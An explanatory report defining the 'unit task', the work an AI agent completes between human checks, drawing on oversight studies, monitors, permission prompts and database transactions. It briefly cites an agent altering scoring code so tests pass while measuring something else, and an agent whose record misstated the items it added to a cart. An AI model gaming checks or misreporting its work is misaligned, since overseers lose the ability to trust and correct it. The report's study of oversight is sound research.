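# The unit task: how much work an AI system completes between human checks

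## What a unit task is

A unit task is the largest piece of work that an AI system carries from instruction to finished result with no human check in between. It measures how much people delegate to the system. It matters for forecasting how a system will do on a long job and for deciding where its human supervisors should spend their time. The phrase comes from 1970s research on how people edit text with computers. This definition adapts it, and no settled literature uses the phrase in exactly this sense.

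Suppose an online shop wants to sell gift cards, and a programmer gives the job to an AI system that writes code. The feature depends on old voucher software with a reported bug, so the system has to fix the bug before it can finish the feature. The fix changes one line. The work therefore contains a line edit inside a bug fix inside a feature.

Which of these is the unit depends on what a person looks at first, not on the job itself. If the programmer approves every edit before the system saves it, the unit is the edit. If she lets the system finish the bug fix and then reads the changed code, the unit is the fix. If she gives the instruction on Monday and first looks on Wednesday, when the gift cards are ready to try, the unit is the whole feature. In the Wednesday case the system also made the edit and the fix with nobody looking, so the definition needs the word "largest" to make the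 feature the unit.

### The basic vocabulary

An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The model proposes an action, and the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out digital work, defines the agent as the model and the harness together. That definition suits this report because the harness often makes the request for human approval. Two products that run the same model can have very different unit tasks if only one requires approval before every edit.

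A step is a single action inside a unit task, such as one tool call, one edit or one search. A human check is an inspection by a person that could change the result before anyone relies on it. A manager's reading of the agent's log a month after the gift cards went on sale is not a human check. A final review is a human check of the finished result.

An automated check is a test, a rule, a proof checker or a second model that inspects the work with no person involved. It counts as part of the unit, however strict it is. An agent that runs the shop's tests forty times, and repairs its code after each failure, has done one unit task if nobody looked at the work in between. Xu and colleagues use "verification" more broadly, for assessment by programs, humans or model-based judges, during the work or after it. Of these, only a human's assessment during the work would divide it into smaller units.

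A benchmark is a set of problems for scoring AI systems. Each problem, called a benchmark item, has a starting state, an instruction and a grader, which is the procedure for deciding whether the agent passed. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the agent gets a reported issue from a popular Python project, and the grader runs the project's tests. A solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others.

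These terms are not standard across the field. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses "task" for what this report calls a benchmark item, and "trial" for one attempt at it. The guide also separates the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. An agent's last message may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The "finished result" of a unit task is an outcome in this sense.

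Grading a benchmark attempt does not count as a human check, even when a person does it, because the grade goes into a score and nobody was going to rely on the work.

The success rate is the share of attempts at a given kind of unit that meet the stated criterion. An agent may pass one item in 90% of attempts and another in 50%, as Anthropic points out, so an average over a mixed set may describe neither. The rate also depends on how strict the criterion is. For example, a programmer might still reject a bug fix that passes the tests.

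### No check along the way, or no check at all

When someone says that an agent did a job "without human checks", they may mean that nobody checked its work until it had finished, or that nobody checked it at all.

Suppose the agent fixes the voucher bug overnight. In one company, a programmer reads the fix in the morning and decides whether to accept it. In another, the fix goes live automatically as soon as the tests pass. The agent has done the same work in both, over the same time, with nobody watching. But a bad fix takes up a few minutes of a programmer's morning at the first company, whereas at the second it reaches customers.

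The definition of a unit task requires only that no human checks the work along the way. Both companies therefore have the same unit task, although only one reviews the work at the end. From here on, we use the term in this sense and specify whether a final review follows in each case.

The stricter meaning, with no check even at the end, would also be reasonable to measure. But it combines how far the agent goes alone with what the company does with the result, which the company can change without changing the agent. Under the stricter meaning, an agent that builds whole features would have no unit task if the team reads its work.

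Xu and colleagues draw a related distinction, work persistence, which is whether delegated work ends when the agent delivers its result or stays open because people still have to assess it, approve it or add to it, or because later events reopen it. This overlaps with whether there is a final review, but it concerns when the agent's responsibility ends. That responsibility can end at delivery even if a person then reads the result, and it can continue for months with no person involved if the agent has to keep responding to events.

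### Why the count matters

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of its units, and a project comes out right only if every unit does. If the project has 5 units, the chance of success is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59%. With 50 units it is about 0.5%. (This assumes that units fail independently of each other and that nobody repairs a failure, and real projects meet neither condition fully.)

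Suppose these are the same project, in which the shop wants five features and each feature takes ten fixes of about the size of the voucher bug. If the 90% is a success rate per feature, the project has a better than even chance of coming out right. If it is a rate per fix, a single feature comes out right only about 35% of the time, and the whole project about once in 200 attempts. The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than a hundred only because one applies the 90% to features and the other to fixes. To complete 90% of features, an agent would have to get about 99% of the fixes right.

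Anthropic's guide uses the same multiplication for a different purpose. An agent that passes an item in 75% of attempts will pass it three times in a row only about 42% of the time, which matters when each customer expects the agent to work for them. In the gift-card project, the attempts are successive pieces of one job rather than repeats of one item.

If a final reviewer checks each of the 50 fixes, catches every failure and sends it back for another try, the project succeeds, but it takes about 56 attempts on average instead of 50. No real reviewer catches everything, but the example shows why a success rate means little unless we know the size of the unit and whether anyone checks the result.

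### Where the phrase comes from

In the 1970s Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell studied how people used early text editors at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. Users worked from a printed manuscript marked with corrections, which they had to make in the computer's copy. *Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems* (Card, 1978) describes one experiment in which the manuscript was an 11-page memo with 73 marked changes. Users broke the job into a series of small edits, "almost completely independent of each other", which Card called unit tasks. He adapted the chapter on this experiment from an earlier report, *The manuscript editing task* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1976), and the three later set out the idea most fully in a textbook.

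That textbook is Card, Moran and Newell (1983), in *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*. There they split the time for a unit task into two parts:

T(unit task) = T(acquire) + T(execute)

The user acquires a unit task by working out what to do next and choosing a method, then executes it by finding the right place in the text, making the change and, optionally, verifying it. Acquiring took 2 or 3 seconds when the user could read the next correction off a marked page, and 5 to 30 seconds in routine design work, where the user had to think of the next task. Executing rarely took more than 20 seconds. Users tended to break up tasks that seemed likely to take longer.

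Card and colleagues used unit tasks to forecast how long a person would need to lay out a journal page on a system that nobody had built yet. They listed the unit tasks for a page and allowed 10 seconds for each, plus 6 seconds whenever the user would have to wait for the computer. On a version of the system that left most of the work to the user, a heading took four unit tasks: setting its font, placing it vertically, placing it horizontally, and numbering it. On a more automatic version, it took one. They forecast 270 seconds a page for the first version and 192 for the second.

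Those totals include a flat 25% extra for errors. Errors could be counted as extra time because users noticed most of their mistakes quickly and routinely corrected them, so a mistake in one edit did not ruin the manuscript. The reviewer in the gift-card project had the same effect, except that here the same person does the work and reviews it.

Card and colleagues also checked whether the units were as independent as the method assumed. After practising a simulated version of the layout job, an expert averaged 8.6 seconds per unit instead of the predicted 10. The researchers took this as a possible sign that neighbouring units affect each other a little. "Nearly independent" seems about right, though one user doing one kind of task is limited evidence.

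One feature of the unit task that carries over to AI agents is its natural boundary. A long job has points between pieces where little of the earlier work has to stay in mind. In a simulated edit, the user had to hold up to five items in memory in the middle of a unit task but only one between unit tasks. Card and colleagues noted that this makes the work easier to interrupt, and a human check of an agent's work is also an interruption.

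Second, the job alone doesn't determine the unit. Card and colleagues insisted that the unit task was "a control construct, not a task construct". Someone who has to change "Alan" to "Allen" in thirteen places may need thirteen unit tasks, while someone who knows the replace-all command needs one. In the gift card example, too, the page of code is the same, and the number of units depends on how people have arranged the work.

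What does not carry over is the thing that sets the size. For a person at a text editor, the most severe limit was probably working memory, the small amount of information that someone can hold in mind at once. Users also stopped when they ran out of information, of marked corrections or of methods they knew. Very few error-free unit tasks lasted more than 30 seconds. None of this involved a supervisor. An agent's unit task ends when somebody else looks, and that may be a long time coming: Xu and colleagues describe coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code as supporting work that runs over several days. (A run of several days is a single unit task only if nobody checked it on the way.)

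In the 1970s, the person who made an edit also verified it, and this "verify" step ended the unit task. When an agent verifies its own edit, the check is automated, so the unit task continues.

Supervision, as well as memory, helped set the size of the old units. Card and colleagues gave error control as a separate cause. One of their editors let users move a paragraph with a single command, which searched for the first line, the last line and the destination, and then moved the text. Few experienced users dared to use it that way, because the command would scramble the document if any of the searches found the wrong line. Instead they used three unit tasks to find each line and check it by eye, and a fourth to make the move. They could have remembered all the steps at once, but they made the units smaller because a mistake was likely and would do a lot of damage. A programmer who makes an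 agent stop for approval before it changes the shop's customer database has much the same reason.

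## What counts as human verification

An approval divides an agent's work into smaller units only if the person who gives it has checked something. Many arrangements put a human "in the loop" without any checking, and counting them as verification makes unit tasks look much smaller than they are.

Spelled out, the definition of a human check sets three conditions for the person who makes it:

- She sees evidence that bears on whether the work is correct.
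- She can change the result, for example by correcting it, rejecting it or stopping the agent.
- She acts before anyone relies on the work.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reach nearly the same conditions out of a concern for accountability. In their view, a human in the loop has no meaningful control if she gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the change that matters. They also make a stricter demand, that her judgment rest on something independent of the agent. A programmer who reads only the agent's own summary of its bug fix has weak evidence, because a false summary will mislead her. Outsiders can seldom tell which checks a system has. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agents and found that 40 made the agent's use of tools clear, while 6 made clear where the checkpoints were.

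When the agent builds the gift-card feature on top of its own bug fix, nobody has relied on the fix yet, because the agent or the programmer can still redo both. But a customer who gets an email from the agent relies on it as soon as she acts on it. So a single overnight run can include code that a programmer checks in the morning and an email that nobody checks.

A check can meet the conditions even if it misses an error. A reviewer who reads the fix carefully but misses the bug has still checked it, so the unit ends there, and how often reviewers miss errors is a separate number.

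### Hard cases

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, which suggests that they read plans but approve commands without reading them.

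Anthropic also tested this directly. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command that would not really run. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting a replacement for the prompts. Testers in an artificial environment also had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, but that doesn't explain the decline within a session.

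A prompt that the user approves by habit does not end the unit, because she has learned nothing about whether the work is correct. Even a prompt that she reads may not end it. If the agent asks to run the shop's tests, she learns what it will do next but not whether the voucher fix is right. The prompt does end a unit if it displays an edit and she reads it before accepting. There is no clear line between reading and clicking, and the best way to find out which is happening is probably to plant an error and see how often people stop it. If they stop it only one time in twenty, their approvals hardly seem to count as checks.

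Anthropic replaced the prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the people caught. Because it is an automated check, it does not end the unit. A good automated reviewer can make a long unit acceptable without shortening it. If most of the old prompts were never real checks, removing them lengthened the unit less than it seems.

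A second model can also help a person to check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for monitors that pick out decisions a user should verify and point to the evidence. In one of their examples, an agent changes the code that scores answers so that it compares meaning instead of requiring an exact match. Every existing test still passes, but the score no longer measures the same thing. If the monitor flags the change, the unit ends when the user looks at it in time to reverse it, but continues if nobody reads the flag.

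An agent that stops to ask a question hands control to a person, but it may not show her any work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that when Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get a password or other access in 12%. Asking for a password does not end the unit task, and neither does asking which currency gift cards should use, because the answer is only a further instruction. Offering a choice between approaches does end it if the agent shows what it has done so far and the user judges that work before choosing.

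A user who watches the agent and may interrupt it can change the result in time, but only if she looks at the work. While she follows it closely enough to spot a mistake, she is checking all the time, and the unit shrinks to a step or two. If the agent is running in a window behind her email, the unit lasts until she comes back to it. An interruption is not always a check. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

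Reading a sample counts as checking the whole batch only if the whole batch waits for the result. Suppose the shop's agent writes 1,000 product descriptions and an employee reads 20 of them. If all 1,000 wait for her decision, she has checked the batch and the unit ends there, though the check is weak. With 10 wrong descriptions in the batch, her sample has only about an 18% chance of including any of them. With 100, the chance is about 88%, so a small sample can show that an agent is failing badly but will usually miss rare mistakes. If the other 980 go online whatever she finds, she has checked only the 20 she read. If she reads her sample after publication, none of the descriptions were checked in time.

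A complaint that arrives a week later does not end the unit, because the customer who could not redeem her gift card had already paid for it. Her complaint may start a new unit if the shop passes it to the agent and asks for a repair. Shi and DiFranzo likewise treat recovery and the chance to contest an outcome as separate from checkpoints. The timing is less clear if the shop first opens the feature to fifty customers and an employee reads their complaints before the general launch, because her check comes too late for those fifty but in time for everyone else.

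### Control before, during and after a run

Much of the work developers do to supervise AI agents is not checking. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes four kinds of oversight work, based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Before a run, developers set the agent's limits and standing instructions, and they planned the job with it. They could watch the agent during the run, and afterwards they reviewed what it had produced.

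Setting limits cannot end a unit, because there is no work to check yet. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Such a list could protect the shop's customer database, but it would do so whether or not anyone was present.

If a developer reads and corrects the agent's draft plan, that counts as a check, so the drafting is one unit and the coding that follows is another. Planning also sets the size of the later units. The developers cut jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, partly because small pieces are easier to review. Card's users similarly split the task of moving a paragraph into four edits.

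Hardly any of the developers watched the agent while it ran. Most never made a point of looking at its reasoning, and those who looked only skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small. If so, the pattern may not hold for the longer runs that have become common since. When a run went wrong, one developer found it more reliable to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again than to correct it partway through.

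The developers talked most about review after the run, and they had developed shortcuts for it. Some judged the work by the plan, assuming the agent had followed it, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Others only skimmed the output, or trusted the agent when they did not know the programming language well enough to judge. How closely they checked depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of serious work, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

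A developer who accepts code only because the tests passed has added nothing to the automated check, so the unit continues. It ends when someone reads the code, as maintainers do before merging a patch, or tries the feature. But if the developer has read the tests and knows what they cover, the results are evidence, and looking at them counts as a human check, even if it is quick.

### What people miss when they do look

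A check can meet all three conditions and still let errors through. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies with Magentic-UI, a system that operates a web browser for its user and records its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran several errands at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Another participant added two side dishes to a pizza order. The participant believed the agent's record, which listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed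 that the agent had added only two.

In the second study, participants used different types of summary to judge finished answers. They identified wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. The comparison is rough because each type of summary came with different tasks.

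Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new display around the list. It linked each requirement and assumption to the text and screenshots behind it. The third study compared this display with the original one:

| | Original display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
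| Average confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People using the new display found errors faster and were more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Confidence rose most among people who were accepting a wrong answer. With so few participants, all of these differences could be due to chance except the extra confidence in wrong answers, for which the evidence is borderline. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

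Misses like these lower the gift-card project's chance of success. With 50 fixes and a 90% success rate on each, the project succeeded about once in 200 attempts without a reviewer, and every time with a perfect one. Suppose the reviewer catches 65% of bad fixes, the best rate from the second study, and never rejects a good one. About 4% of the fixes she accepts will be bad, and the project will succeed only about 15% of the time. The 65% rate comes from people judging answers to web searches, so it is only an illustration for code. But it suggests that a final review of each unit can greatly improve a project's chances and still leave it more likely to fail than succeed.

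### How long agents run between human turns

Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, measured how people supervise agents in ordinary use. It used data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and from Anthropic's public interface, which other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic could not reliably link requests to each other on the public interface, so it examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls individually. A Claude model classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

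The study timed turns in Claude Code. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

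Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show whether experienced users were monitoring the other 91% of turns, because a user who let a turn finish may have followed every step or may not have been watching.

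Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. On the public interface, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Involvement is also a much weaker standard than checking, since a person can steer an agent for an hour without inspecting anything it has made.

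Turn length can understate or overstate the unit task. If a user tells the agent to continue without reading anything, no check has taken place and the unit continues into the next turn. A turn can also contain several checks, if the user reads and approves edits while the agent works. Turn length also measures time rather than work. As Anthropic points out, a faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and so does an agent that splits the job among several copies of itself.

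For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Anthropic had found the opposite, that the agent stopped itself more often than people stopped it. *SWE-chat* covers different users and a later period, but it isn't clear whether either difference explains the gap.

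Users' responses after a turn are more useful for finding the unit. After about 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure. People who correct work have usually looked at it, so probably about half of all turns in this group ended in a real check. The true share could be higher, because a satisfied user may check the work and leave no record of it.

One alternative is to count actions instead of seconds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, with about 5 in a typical novice's session and 12 in an expert's. Counting actions keeps the model's speed from affecting the measure, but a prompt is no better evidence that a person checked the work than the end of a turn is.

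Neither count measures how thinly people spread their attention. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) adds up the hours that Codex, OpenAI's agent, worked for each user in a day. On 11 June 2026, the total was 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee and about 71 hours at the 99th percentile, which is possible only with several agents running at once. Many short turns could add up to 71 hours, so the total doesn't mean that anyone had a 71-hour unit task. But nearly 29% of the OpenAI employees ran five or more agents at once at some point that week, and nobody can follow five agents closely. Outside OpenAI, about two thirds of users never ran more than one at a time.

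### The time-span of discretion

Managers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. Elliott Jaques, a psychoanalyst who studied the Glacier Metal Company in London, wanted a measure of responsibility that would work for both a machine operator and a sales manager. In *Measurement of Responsibility* (1956), he proposed the time-span of discretion, which is roughly the longest time someone could keep using slightly substandard judgment before a superior was in a position to know. A typist whose manager signs her letters every afternoon has a time-span of a few hours. A buyer who chooses suppliers may have a time-span of many months, because poor choices take that long to show.

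Jaques specified slightly substandard work because people tend to notice gross failures early. Work that is a little below standard can continue until somebody inspects it or its effects add up. The guessed aquarium price was an error of this kind.

A late complaint can mark the end of a time-span, because the manager learns from it that the work was poor, but it comes too late to end a unit task. Jaques asked when a superior could tell whether the work was good enough, not merely who was in charge of it, and the same question applies to the unit task.

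Jaques also claimed that people whose jobs have the same time-span agree on what pay would be fair, whatever their occupation. Critics, including the industrial sociologist Alan Fox, objected that ideas of fair pay depend a good deal on custom and social position, and doubted that a single number could rank all jobs. An air-traffic controller's mistake, for example, can come to light within minutes, yet hardly anyone would say that the job carries little responsibility. The measure was also hard to apply, because an analyst had to ask managers how long poor work would go unnoticed, and usually no such case had occurred. Jaques later relied more on the planned completion time of the longest task in a job, which is easier to establish but doesn't measure how long poor work would go unnoticed.

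The unit task avoids the first of these objections because it does not measure how responsible or difficult the work is. A two-minute unit can include an irreversible mistake. Measurement is still a problem, but it is easier with an agent than with an employee, because a company can plant an error in the agent's work and see how long it takes somebody to notice.

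## Where one unit ends and the next begins

A unit cannot extend past a human check, but the work between two checks may contain more than one unit. Suppose the shop's coding agent builds the gift-card feature overnight while another agent answers 1,000 customer emails, and nobody looks at either job until morning. The coding agent has done one unit of work and the email agent has done 1,000.

The gift card feature is one unit because it is atomic, meaning that from outside it is either finished or not. The agent may have made hundreds of edits and abandoned several attempts, but the shop can't sell gift cards until the feature works. The ticket job, by contrast, is visibly half done at midnight, when 500 customers have their answers.

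An agent can finish a unit and still get it wrong, for example if the new feature charges customers twice.

Three tests help to tell whether a stretch of unchecked work is one unit:

- Dependence: later parts build on earlier parts, so separate workers could not simply take a share each.
- Usefulness: a half-finished result does nothing for the person who gave the instruction.
- Containment: the agent takes no irreversible action, meaning one whose effects nobody can undo after a later check, before the end.

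### Dependence and usefulness

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, defines a task in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is therefore a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Finding a few facts in ten million words of text is also many smaller tasks, because many people could each search a portion. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

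METR needs this rule because it rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Without it, anyone could make a 1,000-hour task by stringing short ones together. The definition doesn't include human checks, so a METR task and a unit task can differ. If a person inspects the debugging halfway through, one METR task becomes two unit tasks.

The parts of longer jobs seem to depend less on each other. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR points out that debugging one failing test is very hard to split between people, because each action depends on everything before it. A simple browser game, about a day's work, has separable parts, but they keep affecting each other. A month-long project divides much more easily, for instance into a checkout page and an inventory page. Cotra suspects that very few tasks are intrinsically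 a year long, though a mathematician's work on one hard conjecture may be an exception.

If she is right, an agent that works unchecked for months has probably completed several units. But she also doubts that big projects divide cleanly, because splitting a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to see the whole might itself take two months. Benchmarks provide little evidence either way because, as METR (2026) notes, its tasks are all self-contained, while most human work that takes months requires collaboration.

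To find where a unit ends, we can ask how much a new worker would need to know to take over at a given point. Card's users had less to remember between edits than in the middle of one. Someone taking over the gift-card feature at midnight would need to know what the agent had tried and why, while someone taking over the tickets would need only the next ticket.

How useful the work is depends on the instruction. If the coding agent stops at midnight, it may leave a repaired voucher system and a half-finished gift-card page. The repair is worth having, but the shop asked for gift cards and still cannot sell any.

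Dependence and usefulness can place the boundary between units differently. An agent that has searched half of the ten million words without finding the facts has nothing useful to deliver, even though the portions of text are independent. Dependence seems the better guide here, because the purpose of counting units is to apply a success rate to them, and a rate measured on one portion should apply to the next.

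### The comparison with a database transaction

Database engineers have used the word "atomic" in this sense for decades. To transfer £100, a bank's computer subtracts it from one account and adds it to another. If the computer crashes in between, the money disappears. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes the standard protection, which is to group both steps into a transaction that either takes effect completely or leaves no trace.

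When a transaction succeeds, it commits, and its changes become permanent. If it fails, it aborts, and the system undoes the changes made so far, a process called rollback. The system does this using a log that records the old value behind every change. Rollback can reverse only the changes the log covers. Gray compares the log to the string Theseus followed out of the Labyrinth, which let him retrace his steps but did not undo the Minotaur's death.

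The terms correspond to parts of a unit task as follows:

| Database transaction | Unit task |
| --- | --- |
| Begin | A person gives the instruction |
| Action | Step |
| Commit | The finished result takes effect, for example when the feature goes live |
| Abort and rollback | The shop throws away the agent's copy of the code |
| Compensating transaction | A refund, a cancellation or a correction |

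If there is a final review, it comes just before the commit. Without one, passing the automated checks is enough.

The containment test comes from Gray's rule for actions that no system can undo, such as dispensing cash. He calls these "real" actions and holds them back until the transaction commits. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to agents. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. The bookings go through immediately because the agent can cancel them, though perhaps for a fee. The software queues the email, notifies the agent that it is queued, and sends it only when the whole trip is settled. If the flight booking fails, the software cancels the other bookings in reverse order and deletes the email. In a test, it sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not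 have. This result depends on engineers having already marked email as irreversible.

Once a transaction has committed, it can be corrected only by another transaction that compensates for it. Gray's example is a worker who was underpaid and gets a second payment. Long jobs need such compensation even before they finish. A travel agent may spend weeks arranging a trip, and each airline or hotel regards its own booking as complete. If the customer cancels, the agent has to cancel each booking. The database can't lock the records for weeks, because other users need them. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones. The system then either completes them all or runs compensating transactions for those already done. The long transaction is no longer atomic, because outsiders can see and act on a booking before anyone knows whether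 the trip will happen.

For agents, the comparison fails most clearly with email, because the client may act on a message before the agent's correction arrives. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that compensation is a separate operation that can also fail. Holding messages back doesn't fully solve the problem. If a job ends with two emails and the second fails to send, Atomix cannot recall the first. And an agent that needs the client's answer before it can continue can't hold its question back.

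Even work that stays inside a company can be hard to roll back. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) list three requirements for restoring something exactly: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. They also tested undoing an agent's mistake in a file that a colleague had since edited. Restoring the saved copy removed the colleague's work along with the mistake. Merging the versions worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they overlapped, the software could not resolve the conflict.

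Databases also have written rules for what counts as a valid state, such as that accounts must balance. An agent's automated checks cover only part of what the user wants, so a unit can pass every test, commit, and still be wrong.

A transaction is usually smaller than a unit task. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend making a transaction the smallest piece of work whose effects must either all be kept or all be undone, whereas a unit task is the largest piece that nobody checks along the way. An agent that builds the gift-card feature may run dozens of database transactions on a test copy of the shop's data within one unit task.

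### A million steps in one unit

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575 moves.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built to have a language model work through all of these moves. Earlier experiments had asked a model for the whole list at once, which usually worked with up to five or six disks and almost never with many more.

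MAKER used a fresh model call for each move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which the software passed on to the next call. No call received the full history, so the prompt contained little that could confuse the model. The researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model by 2025 standards.

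The model made an error roughly once in 1,000 moves, which would be a good score on most benchmarks but is hopeless over a million moves in a row. MAKER therefore put every move to a vote. It asked for at least three answers and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, with k set to 3. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and, as the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

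1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

For p = 0.999, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If the model always made the same mistake in a certain position, more votes would not correct it. Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. They also discarded badly formatted or very long answers before the vote, because those were signs of confusion. Answers over about 700 tokens (word fragments) were wrong about 10% of the time. Some positions were still unusually hard, and one move took 18 rounds.

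MAKER solved the puzzle without a wrong move, using more than three million model calls. This was one full run, so it shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how often it would.

Each move was a step, and the votes were automated checks. No person judged any of the moves, so the whole puzzle was the unit. It passes all three tests, since every move starts from the position the last one left, a half-moved stack doesn't solve the puzzle, and nothing irreversible happens outside the system. If a person had approved each move, the same work would have been over a million units.

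The number of steps in a unit depends on the method. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle. An agent allowed to write and run one could complete the same unit, with the same result, in a step or two, much as the replace-all command turns thirteen edits into one.

MAKER's method needs very small steps. At the same error rate, a call that had to make 1,000 moves would get them all right only 37% of the time, and one that had to make 10,000 would do so about once in 22,000 tries. Too few answers would be correct to win a vote. The method also needs answers that the software can compare. With the strategy given, each position has one right move, but two good repairs of the voucher bug would rarely be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. They mostly leave the harder problem, working out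 the strategy and the steps, to future work.

### Batches, teams, early emails and endless jobs

The 1,000 tickets fail every test for being one unit. No reply depends on another, finishing only 500 replies still helps 500 customers, and the shop can't take back a reply once the agent sends it. Treating the batch as one unit would also give a useless success rate. If the agent gets 99% of tickets right, its chance of getting all 1,000 right is about 1 in 23,000, even though about 990 customers will get good answers.

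Errors in separate units are not always independent. An agent that misreads the refund policy may give the same wrong answer to every customer who wants a refund, even though each ticket is still a separate unit. The unit changes if the shop asks for a report on what customers complain about most. The report is then the unit, and reading each ticket is a step towards it.

Parallel sub-agents are agents that work at the same time on parts of a job. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent gives parts of a user's question to sub-agents and combines what they find. If the user sees only the final answer, all of this work is one unit, and the lead agent's reading of the findings is an automated check. The number of agents makes no difference. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's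 Last Theorem. If nobody inspected the proof before it was complete, the agents together completed one unit.

Pieces of work can depend on each other even when different agents do them at the same time. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes an example. Cursor, which makes coding software, had teams of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Its older system got stuck on conflicting edits to the same code. In the newer one, planning agents sometimes built the same thing twice in incompatible ways, until Cursor had them record their decisions in shared documents.

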